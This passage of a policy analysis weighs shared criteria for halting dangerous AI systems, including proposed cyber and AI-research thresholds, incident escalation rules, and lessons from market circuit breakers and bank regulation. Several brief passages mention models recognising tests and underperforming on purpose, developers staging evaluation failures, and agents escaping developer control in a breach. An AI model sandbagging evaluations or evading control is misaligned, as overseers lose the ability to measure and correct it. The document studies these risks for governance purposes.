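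Other differences could make companies more likely to wait than students. A student saves a few euros by refusing to help, but a developer might save hundreds of millions of dollars by refusing to halt. Unlike a student, a company may also have a legal reason to avoid learning about an incident, because discovering one can start a reporting deadline.

Decisions within a company are also spread across many people. In the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, different OpenAI staff saw different warning signs, and one team's warning didn't reach the leaders who later needed it. The bystander experiments may therefore be more useful for understanding an on-call team than for predicting a board's decision. Employees who see the same alert are individuals, and each may reasonably assume that a colleague has already dealt with it.

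The experiments are better evidence that ambiguity and divided responsibility delay action than of how large the effect is. Both plausibly delay halts by companies and agencies too, but the share of emergencies with three parties that go unanswered won't necessarily be 35 percent.

### What a shared criterion would change

Suppose the developer, host and state in the freight example all required a halt when an agent causes more than $10 million in damage by breaking into other people's systems. The $20 million incident would then meet all three parties' criteria, and the gap would disappear.

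The criterion would be less vague, but some uncertainty would remain. On the first day, estimates of the damage might range from $5 million to $40 million, and the developer would have reason to prefer the lowest. But the parties would at least be arguing about an amount of money instead of the meaning of "sufficient", and they would eventually settle the argument using invoices and repair bills.

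A shared criterion does not by itself stop the parties from waiting, because it does not change how much each would lose by halting the system or from the disaster. The parties in Diekmann's model already agree that the system is dangerous. Even so, when a party would lose half as much by halting the system as it would from the disaster, there is a 35 percent chance that none of three parties acts.

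A shared criterion could even make waiting more likely. When criteria differ, a party may know that an incident meets only its own, so it can't expect anyone else to act. It is then in the same position as a lone party, which always acts if it would lose less from a halt than from the disaster. Under a shared criterion, the same party could reasonably hope that one of the other two would act first.

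The simplest remedy is to name who acts first. The developer might have one hour to stop the agent, after which the host would have to isolate the machines. The host would know when to stop waiting, and the developer couldn't expect the host to step in sooner. Lawmakers could instead fine every party that failed to act. If the fine were larger than the cost of a halt, each party would act regardless of what it expected the others to do, but the host might shut down machines after the developer had already fixed the problem.

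### When the most cautious party decides

If any party can halt a system alone, there's also the opposite danger that one may halt it when it shouldn't. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider parties that all want what's best for everyone but make random errors in judging an action. If each can act alone, the party with the most favorable estimate of the action decides for the whole group. The problem resembles an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

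Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same thing happens when any party can block something worthwhile. Suppose a model's true net benefit is 1 and the parties' errors in estimating it have a standard deviation of 1. Any one party has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the model does more harm than good. If three parties can each halt the model, the chance that at least one will do so by mistake is about 40 percent. With five parties, it is 58 percent.

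Mismatched criteria can stop too many systems as well as too few. Suppose three parties use different criteria, each of which detects 60 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. If their errors are independent and each party halts the systems it flags, together they will halt 94 percent of dangerous systems and 14 percent of safe ones. If all three used the same one of those criteria and the same evidence, they would halt only 60 percent of dangerous systems and 5 percent of safe ones. The current mix of criteria may therefore catch some dangerous systems that a single shared criterion would miss.

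Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a party tempted to act alone should first consider why the others disagree. The parties could also share their evidence, defer to an existing institution or hold a majority vote. In the example with three parties, requiring two to agree would cut the chance of mistakenly halting the beneficial model from 40 percent to about 7 percent. But for a model as harmful as that one is beneficial, the same rule would raise the chance of failing to halt it from less than half a percent to about 7 percent. A vote therefore makes sense when a mistaken halt and a missed danger would do about the same harm, but not when the missed danger could be a catastrophe.

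A halt is also easier to undo than many of the actions that worry Bostrom and colleagues, such as publishing how to make a dangerous virus. They say the problem is milder when others can reverse the action. They also admit that people who defied their peers have often done good, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online critique, takes this admission as evidence against their proposal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones.

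Whether waiting too long or halting too soon is the bigger danger depends largely on who bears the losses from a halt. The parties in the unilateralist's curse lose nothing personally by acting, whereas a volunteer in Diekmann's model bears the full loss. A developer that loses revenue every day its model is offline is more like Diekmann's volunteer and will tend to wait too long. An official who loses little by stopping a safe model is more likely to act too soon, and a host that sells a competing model might even profit from the mistake.

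## Proposals for common thresholds and how they would be measured

Parties that want to share a criterion must agree on both its wording and how to measure it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a July 2026 paper by Anterola and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt so far. It proposes common floors for developers, which are minimum criteria that all of them share and any of them may make stricter. Each floor has a fixed test, so that an outside auditor could check whether a model had met it. The paper covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, but it has no working floor for biological weapons.

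### Putting a dollar figure on a release

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues apply their expected-harm formula (attempts × probability of success × harm per success) to ten kinds of attack, with and without the AI model. They add up the differences and scale the total by the release multiplier.

Password phishing contributes the most. The paper assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI, of which 10 percent succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. It assumes that if anyone could use a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April 2026, there would be 16 million more attempts, of which 12 percent would succeed, adding $19.2 billion. All ten kinds of attack together add $67.9 billion to an existing $500 billion a year.

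The table shows how the result changes with the type of release and with the estimate of existing cybercrime.

| Who can use the model | Added harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
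| Anyone, with stronger safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues warn that most of these inputs are their own estimates. The $500 billion comes from an outside study, which estimated that the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues then chose numbers for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would be $500 billion. The release multipliers, which matter most for deciding who may use a model, aren't based on measurements either.

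The paper compares the results with $1 billion a year, a figure borrowed from California's law, which applies it to a single incident. The added harm from public access exceeds $1 billion on every estimate of existing cybercrime. With access limited to vetted customers, it stays below that amount, but only because the paper assumes that vetting works extremely well. On the middle estimate, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to stay within the threshold. At 2 percent, the added harm would be about $1.4 billion.

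The probability of success is also uncertain. For attacks on large companies, the paper uses 60 percent, Mythos Preview's success rate in a simulation. Multiplying the chances of completing each stage of such an attack, as the paper also does, gives 8.4 percent. Anterola and colleagues do not resolve this sevenfold gap. Using the lower figure would cut the $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, so the conclusion about public access would still hold. The calculation also omits how AI helps defenders, but even if better defenses canceled all the added harm from phishing and other low-skill attacks, about $18 billion would remain.

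### The cyber floor

A model meets the cyber floor by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network using at most 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Meeting the floor triggers stronger safeguards. The floor doesn't depend on any of the dollar figures above.

| Model | Release | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 15 |
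| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. GPT-5.5's 2 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56 percent. The same calculation for Mythos Preview gives roughly 26 to 88 percent, so the ranges overlap a lot. An earlier report on Mythos Preview found only 3 complete attacks in 10.

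Anterola and colleagues try to prevent a single lucky attempt from determining whether a model meets the floor. Their rule requires the lower end of the range estimated for the model's success rate to be above zero. But one complete attack is always enough to satisfy this rule. With 1 success in 10 attempts, for example, the lower end is about 0.3 percent. This may be harmless, since a model is unlikely to get through 32 steps by luck.

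Because a single success meets the floor, the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has an 18 percent chance of meeting the floor in 10 attempts and an 87 percent chance in 100. Ten attempts can also miss a much more dangerous model, since one that succeeds 20 percent of the time will fail all ten in about 11 percent of tests. The paper proposes that testers fix the number of attempts in advance but doesn't specify a number.

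Models got up to 59 percent further when testers raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of leveling off. So a model that never succeeds in the test might succeed for an attacker who uses more tokens.

A stricter rule could require the lower end of the range to exceed 5 percent. Mythos Preview would meet this requirement and GPT-5.5 would not. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero because anyone who proposed 5 percent would have to justify choosing it over 3 or 10. They also point out that no model had completed the attack before 2026, so the first success marked a real change.

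In April, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test, but Anthropic's policy required nothing in response because it had no cyber threshold. Under the floor, both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards.

As of December 2026, this floor is useful mainly for companies that are still catching up, because OpenAI's Astra is far better at hacking than either April model. The paper proposes two higher levels, one for finding unknown software flaws without human help and one for breaking into well-defended targets from start to finish. It doesn't define a trigger for either level as exactly as it does for the floor, although developers now have to make decisions at those higher levels.

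### Why there is no biological floor

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each one. In an invented example with only two stages, planning succeeds 80 percent of the time and production 1 percent, which makes 0.8 percent overall. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise the total only to 1 percent, while one that raised production to 10 percent would raise it to 8 percent.

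Most existing tests measure knowledge and planning, where models already do very well. On a test of practical virology, the best models score about 52 percent, compared with 22 percent for experts, but the test covers only part of one stage. Anthropic has run trials that come closer to covering the whole process. People helped by Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as people without it. For Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just below the 2.0 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, other researchers can't repeat them, and a model that recognizes a test may deliberately underperform.

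For biological attacks, the paper only describes what a floor might look like, because there have been almost no sophisticated attacks in modern times against which to check an estimate of how often one would succeed. Cyber researchers can check their estimates against thousands of real attacks. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of a biological attack, and a computer would combine their estimates many times to reflect their uncertainty. The floor would apply if the model at least doubled the chance of success in the 90th-percentile result, with the gain coming from the difficult physical stages. Nobody has yet collected these estimates.

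The paper acknowledges that laboratory automation and AI design tools are already making the physical stages easier, so the lack of a common minimum threshold is no reason for reassurance. Until one exists, developers still need their own biological thresholds, even if outsiders can't compare them.

### Measuring the pace of AI research

For automated AI research, the paper's measure is how fast models are improving. A developer meets the floor if AI makes its progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

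Anterola and colleagues chose these numbers to fit the companies' existing thresholds. Anthropic's doubled pace, kept up for a year, produces one extra year of progress. If OpenAI's fivefold pace "for several months" means three months, a company makes 15 months of progress in that time, which is also one extra year. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating", which is compatible with either.

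Testers would measure progress with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, its models gained 16 points in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and another 16 points in the 134 days between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. The second gain was about 2.7 times as fast as the first, so Anthropic had not met the floor in April.

The two companies' thresholds are equivalent only at the point where the paper compares them. A company that improved its models at four times the normal pace for a year would gain three extra years of progress, three times what Anthropic's threshold requires, and still wouldn't meet the common floor. Lawmakers could close this gap by limiting the total extra progress over any 12 months instead of the speed of progress.

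The measurement also comes late, because it shows how quickly a company built its newest model, before that model could help with research. A jump in the index might also come from a larger computing budget instead of automation, although Anterola and colleagues reasonably argue that very fast progress calls for extra care whatever its cause.

### Limits stated as probabilities

A regulator could instead limit the probability of a disaster. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, for example, expects a new plant to keep the risk of accidents at its site that would kill 100 or more people below 1 in 100,000 per year, and sets an objective of 1 in 10 million. For any one person living nearby, the figures are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. When a risk falls between the two figures, the operator must keep reducing it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate.

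Expected harm can be the same for a small accident and a larger, less likely one. A 1 in 1,000 annual chance of killing one person and a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of killing 100 people both equal 0.001 expected deaths a year. A society may reasonably worry more about the larger accident, and a regulator can set a separate limit on its probability. This matters for AI because most of the $67.9 billion in the cyber calculation comes from huge numbers of small crimes, while developers' frameworks are mainly about catastrophes.

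*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes standard risk management as setting the limit first, which Stelling and colleagues also recommend. The cyber floor instead started from test results. It marks the point at which models gained a new ability, and nobody has asked the public how much harm from that ability they would accept.

It is difficult to show that a model meets a probability limit. To show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a safeguard fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, a developer would need about 300,000 attempts without a single failure. Automated tests can reach that number, but real attackers would also try things the testers hadn't thought of. Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by estimating how often each pump or valve fails and combining the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson,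 Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail. General-purpose AI models work in too many settings to make such a list, and they can fail in ways that hide the error.

Jackson and colleagues also find no agreement on the best methods for AI, even though the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to use the "state of the art". If a regulator adopted the nuclear figures for AI now, two competent teams' risk estimates for the same model could differ by a factor of a thousand. Nobody could yet tell whether a model met a probability limit.

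### Escalation rules for international incidents

Thresholds based on tests apply before anything has gone wrong. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for what to do afterward, using eight criteria to sort incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that call for sharing information ("alert") and those that need no international response ("discard").

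An assessor first checks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the rules cover that field. The assessor then immediately marks three kinds of incident "escalate", even if nobody has been hurt: help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights and loss of control by the developer. The assessor groups other incidents with earlier ones that share a cause, and judges how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it can be undone. A near miss can still lead to an alert.

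Grouping would help with repeated incidents like the freight company's, because an assessor would consider their combined damage. The breach of Hugging Face would probably have gone straight to "escalate", since OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

Gomez and colleagues tried the rules on ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The rules worked well for sudden, serious events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, but less well when many small harms added up. For example, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualized images an hour at its peak, but no single kind of harm reached the "severe" level. The assessors still escalated the case after considering the images together, so the result depended heavily on their judgment. The test was also fairly easy, since it covered only ten incidents, chosen by the people who wrote the rules.

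Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A rule that treated this as an incident would always be triggered, and officials would soon ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an unusual change, such as a sudden rise in the share of users affected. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, because OpenAI and Anthropic use different categories.

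### Which parties would have to act

None of these proposals would require cloud hosts to act, and only a few would halt a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in June, writing that the release of models that don't meet high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also called for legal speed limits on AI systems that improve AI. A developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that cites Reuters, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. A waiting period is much easier to check than a capability test, because an auditor needs only two dates and a definition of a new frontier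 model. It would delay safe and dangerous models equally.

| Proposal | Condition | Consequence | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber floor | One complete simulated attack | Stronger safeguards | Developers |
| AI research floor | Five times the normal pace for three months | Extra safety measures | Developers |
| Nuclear-style limit | Yearly probability of a large accident | Risk reduction, or no approval for a new plant | Operators, with a regulator as judge |
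| Escalation rules | Severe harm across borders, or one of three urgent events | International coordination | Authorities that handle incident reports |
| Amodei's waiting period | A new frontier model | Halt of one internal use for 60 to 90 days | Developers |

Anterola and colleagues deliberately leave the decision about release to each company. They acknowledge that nobody could enforce their floors today, because California can penalize developers only for breaking their own frameworks. They think the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to California's law is the most likely way to make the floors enforceable.

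Hosts could still use a common floor. A cloud contract could require a developer to tell its host when a model meets the cyber floor, and to agree in advance on which machines the host may isolate in an emergency. The host wouldn't have to judge the model or read the developer's data. Hosts that sell access to other companies' models also help determine the release multiplier, since their identity checks affect which customers can use them, and an audit of the developer alone would miss this.

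A regulator would need a rule for what to do when a model meets the common minimum threshold. A law might give officials 30 days to review the model's safeguards and let them halt its release if the developer hadn't provided evidence that the safeguards worked. Without such a rule, finding that a model had met the threshold might give officials no new power to act.

### Would a floor become a ceiling?

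Companies might treat a minimum as all that anyone can expect of them. The danger is greatest for the AI research floor, which Anterola and colleagues set at the least demanding of the companies' thresholds. Anthropic could replace its own threshold with the common one and truthfully say that it met the industry standard.

The paper answers that companies are already under pressure to match their least careful competitor, and that a common minimum would limit how far they can lower their standards. This is convincing for cyber risk, where Anthropic has no threshold and any minimum would be an improvement, but less convincing for AI research. A law could deal with the problem by forbidding a company to weaken its existing threshold when it adopts the common one.

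### Tests that wear out or invite cheating

Benchmarks soon become too easy. Anterola and colleagues rejected one popular set of hacking problems because the best models already solve about 93 percent of them. A minimum threshold based only on whether a model can complete an attack isn't badly affected, because a model that always succeeds has clearly met it. But testers need a steady supply of harder problems to tell stronger models apart.

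Cheating is the more serious problem. Companies want high scores on most tests, but here a company may want its model to fail, and a low score is easier to arrange than a high one. It could give the model poor tools, stop after a few attempts, or delay a release so that progress looks slower. The choice of problems also affects the score. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent on part of a benchmark, while the best published result on the full set was about 20 percent. A model could also recognize a test and underperform without anyone at the company intending it.

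Fixing the tools, budget and number of attempts in advance would prevent the simplest ways of manipulating a test, but outside testers would help more. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and asked governments to require the same of other companies. With this access, evaluators could see unfinished models and the training process, which would make a staged failure harder to hide.

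OpenAI has proposed making CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the plan, objects that it "reads as a list of obligations but is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". A common floor has unstated prerequisites too. Lawmakers could require the cyber test next month, but the requirement would mean little until someone had trained the testers and given them access.

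### One mistake shared by everyone

If every developer relies on the same test, they will all miss whatever it misses. The simulated network attack always begins from the same starting point, so every company might miss a model that is unusually good at tricking employees into letting it in.

A common floor would lead every company to miss the same dangerous models only if it replaced their own criteria. A company that keeps its own test alongside the common one will catch some dangerous models that the common test misses, which is another reason to stop companies from treating the floor as all they need to do. A false alarm in the common test would do less harm, because it would trigger safeguards and every model could keep running.

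### Antitrust law

Agreements among competitors can be illegal even when the competitors mean well. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of other subscribers. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs claim the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions.

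Their main evidence consists of public statements. On September 12, Amodei called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The leaders of the other three companies said they agreed the same day. The lawsuit also cites *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development.

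The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to what they call the "shortcut" of a private agreement. By their own account, then, a developer could read a paper by independent researchers and adopt the cyber floor by itself. But if four rivals adopted it in the same week, the timing might look like evidence of an agreement, as the statements of September 12 did.

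The legal risk probably also depends on what the companies agree to do. Customers can still buy a model if competing developers agree to strengthen its safeguards, but not if they agree to withhold it. The risk is therefore likely to be highest for the agreements that would most help companies halt together.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies don't need to wait for a waiver before starting those discussions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because the companies could use it to stifle competition. His concern is reasonable, since a large developer could support a minimum standard that requires expensive tests partly to keep smaller rivals out.

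A floor imposed by a legislature or regulator would avoid most of these problems, because each company would be obeying a public rule instead of a deal with its competitors. Officials could also pay for small developers' tests. In the United States this would need support that doesn't yet exist, as President Trump has rejected the September calls for regulation.

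## What shared halting criteria achieved in markets, banking, hospitals and nuclear power

AI developers haven't yet adopted common minimum criteria for halting a system, so the best evidence on whether shared criteria make people act sooner comes from other fields. Stock exchanges, bank regulators, hospitals and nuclear plants have all adopted shared criteria for at least some decisions about when to stop something or call for help.

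A shared criterion can have up to three parts: a common measure, which is a number or sign that everybody looks at; a mandatory response, which a person must take or a machine takes automatically once the measure reaches a set level; and a named first actor, the party that must act first. An office fire alarm has all three, in the smoke reading, the automatic siren and the control panel that sounds it.

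### Stock exchanges on May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the flash crash. At its lowest point the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent.

The United States had a rule for halting the whole market, but it required the Dow to fall by 10 percent. The crash also came after 2:30 p.m., when even a fall of that size wouldn't have stopped trading. Benzinga's *SEC Report*, which quotes the official findings, confirms that the crash triggered none of the market-wide halts.

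The exchanges also had their own rules. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed or briefly paused trading in a stock when its price moved too far, to give more buyers and sellers time to arrive. No other exchange did this, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*, so a stock could be paused at the NYSE and still trading elsewhere. An official of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later said in a speech that the NYSE's limits had intermittently halted trading in a significant number of stocks around the time of the crash. Other exchanges had also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, a sister exchange that listed most exchange-traded funds.

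A halt at one exchange can make prices fall faster at the others. Suppose buyers are offering to take 10,000 shares of a company near the current price, and the exchange with 6,000 of those offers pauses. A seller with 8,000 shares could have sold them all near that price before the pause, but now finds buyers for only 4,000 and has to accept much lower offers for the rest. Many trading firms also had their own automatic pauses, which removed more buyers.

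Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that "disparate trading rules and conventions across the exchanges" had made the disruption worse. The futures and stock market regulators listed these differences as a question for further review in their preliminary report (CFTC and SEC, 2010). The SEC speech also said it had been easy "to jump to the conclusion" that the NYSE's pauses and the other problems were related. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence that mismatched rules caused much of the damage.

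One automatic halt seems to have helped. The agencies' final findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* describe a five-second pause in trading of a widely used futures contract on the S&P 500 index. Prices steadied after the pause and then began to rise. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange ran the whole market for that contract, so it didn't have to wait for another exchange to act, and traders couldn't sell the contract elsewhere. But this was a single event, and prices might have recovered without the pause.

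### Common limits and the halts of March 2020

Two weeks after the crash, the SEC said it was working with the exchanges on a limit that would pause trading in individual stocks. In June 2010 the exchanges began pausing trading in any S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

A more elaborate system, introduced in 2013, sets the same price limits for all exchanges, requires them all to pause and specifies which one acts first. For most large companies, no exchange may carry out a trade more than 5 percent above or below the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which all the others must observe.

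The exchanges also tightened the market-wide rule. If the S&P 500 falls by 7 percent, trading stops everywhere for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 percent, and at 20 percent the market closes for the day. The index was down about 8.6 percent at its lowest point on May 6, 2010, so the new rule would have stopped trading that afternoon.

The 7 percent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic. Trading stopped within five minutes of the opening on March 9 and almost immediately on March 16. Each time, all the exchanges stopped together without having to discuss whether the fall was serious enough.

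It's harder to say whether the halts helped. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, but nobody knows how far it would have fallen without a pause. An industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The group included the exchanges that ran the system, so its judgment wasn't fully independent.

An earlier sell-off exposed a weakness in the common measure. On August 24, 2015, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10 percent below their previous closing price in the first 15 minutes of trading, according to an SEC research note in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The largest fund that tracks the index fell by almost 8 percent, but the index fell by only about 5 percent, too little to trigger the market-wide halt. The index fell less partly because many stocks hadn't yet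 opened on the NYSE, so the figure every exchange relied on still included their old prices.

### Whether traders rush as a limit nears

A known limit can also lead people to act in ways that bring it closer. Shareholders who expect trading to stop at a 7 percent fall may sell at 6 percent, because they might be unable to sell later. Economists call this the magnet effect. In a 1994 model, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed that it could make prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

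The evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far a stock's price could move in a day. They found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit, the one that matters in a crash.

China had a worse experience in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5 percent fall and a full closure after a 7 percent fall. On January 7 the market reached both levels within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. The small gap between the levels gave investors a strong reason to sell as soon as the pause ended. Investors were also worried about the Chinese economy, so the rule may not have been the only cause of the fall.

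An AI developer that expects its next test to require a halt might similarly be tempted to hurry a model's release before running the test.

### Capital ratios and American banks

Exchanges can measure a price fall as it happens, but a bank may be in trouble long before its accounts show it. Regulators mainly watch a bank's capital, the part of its funding that belongs to its owners. A bank with $100 million in loans, $92 million in deposits and $8 million in capital can lose $8 million before it owes more than it owns.

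Until 1991, American regulators had wide discretion over what to do when a bank's capital ran low, and they preferred to work with the bank informally. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, sampled 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. In about half, the regulators' efforts neither improved capital nor corrected the underlying problems, according to its report *Bank Supervision* (1991).

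Later that year Congress created prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to act as a bank's capital falls (*12 U.S.C. § 1831o*). The table shows how the system worked at the time of the financial crisis that began in 2007. Banks also had to meet other ratios, and the calculation counted safer loans at less than their full value.

| Category | Total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Main consequence |
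|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10 percent or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8 percent or more | Limits on some less stable deposits |
| Undercapitalized | Under 8 percent | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6 percent | Stricter measures, which can include replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | A separate test: tangible equity of 2 percent or less of total assets | Regulators generally must close the bank within 90 days |

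GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, 223 were still in trouble and 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund. Only 30, about 5 percent, were open and out of trouble.

The system was meant to protect the deposit insurance fund, but all 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for 25 banks that failed without first falling into the bottom three categories. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower under prompt corrective action, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With only 25 banks for comparison, the analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit.

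The main problem was that a bank's capital falls late, because borrowers may stop paying months before the bank records the full loss. At the end of 2007, troubled loans and repossessed property made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that would later fail, compared with 1 percent at similar healthy banks. Nearly half of the undercapitalized banks that failed had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less.

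Regulators usually spotted a bank's problems before it failed. GAO reviewed 252 banks that failed between January 2008 and September 2010, and found that regulators had put 82.5 percent of them on watch lists in the two years before failure. For those banks, the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But listing a bank obliged regulators only to monitor it more closely. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until their last 180 days.

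Regulators acted faster after June 2009, when the share fell to about 22 percent. The capital rule hadn't changed, so they had probably learned from the many banks that had already failed.

GAO's results may also understate the system's value. Officials told GAO that banks often held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, a benefit that a study of failing banks wouldn't capture. They also said the rule helped state regulators close banks despite strong pressure to delay, and that the 90-day period gave possible buyers time to inspect a bank and make a higher bid.

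### A healthy ratio at a failing bank

Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in March 2023 before either had fallen to the capital thresholds. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had a core capital ratio of 12 percent at the end of 2022, above the average for banks of its size, and Signature's was 10 percent. The two failures cost the insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion. Both banks had grown very quickly and relied on large uninsured deposits, which customers tend to withdraw when they get nervous.

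The Federal Reserve identified weaknesses in how Silicon Valley Bank managed its cash as early as 2018. Its examiners were supposed to consider ten factors when deciding whether to take stronger action. One was the "volume" of unresolved concerns, but the guidance didn't specify how many were too many. The Federal Reserve started an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and hadn't finished it when the bank failed eight months later. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervised Signature Bank, raised concerns about Signature's cash planning in 2018 that were never resolved. The FDIC issued an enforcement action the day before Signature failed.

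GAO thinks the vague guidance could have contributed to the Federal Reserve's delay. GAO (2024), published that November, said the lack of enforceable risk management guidelines could also have contributed. This is plausible but hard to prove, since most examiners GAO interviewed said the procedures were clear and easy to apply.

GAO has recommended since 2011 that regulators consider mandatory triggers based on earlier signs of trouble, such as poor loans or heavy reliance on one type of borrower. Federal Reserve officials defended their discretion because it lets examiners adapt to each bank and to new risks. FDIC officials said the signs that mattered in past crises might not matter in the next one. An earlier trigger would also catch more healthy banks, which would then spend money on unnecessary repairs. By February 2026 Congress hadn't acted, and in August the Federal Reserve was still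 evaluating its procedures, according to GAO.

### ABLV: two tests of failure

American banking regulators shared one definition of low capital, whereas in Europe two tests of a bank called ABLV gave opposite answers.

On February 13, 2018, the US Treasury announced a plan to cut off ABLV, a Latvian bank it accused of money laundering, from the dollar system. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. Ten days later the European Central Bank declared both ABLV and its Luxembourg subsidiary "failing or likely to fail", judging that they would soon be unable to pay their debts.

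A second European body, the Single Resolution Board, then had to decide whether to manage the failure itself. Its *Notice summarising the decision taken in respect of ABLV Bank Luxembourg SA* (2018) explains that the board declined because the subsidiary was small and provided no essential services, so a rescue wasn't in the public interest. The board left the matter to national law and expected Luxembourg to wind the bank up.

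On March 9 a Luxembourg court refused to order the liquidation of ABLV's subsidiary there. According to the General Court (2020), an EU court that later heard a challenge from ABLV's shareholders, one reason was that the subsidiary still met its coverage ratios, which compare a bank's resources with its obligations. Bloomberg Gadfly's *Europe's Struggle to Shut a Bank Accused of Corruption* (2018) reports that the case for liquidation was described in court as "pure speculation".

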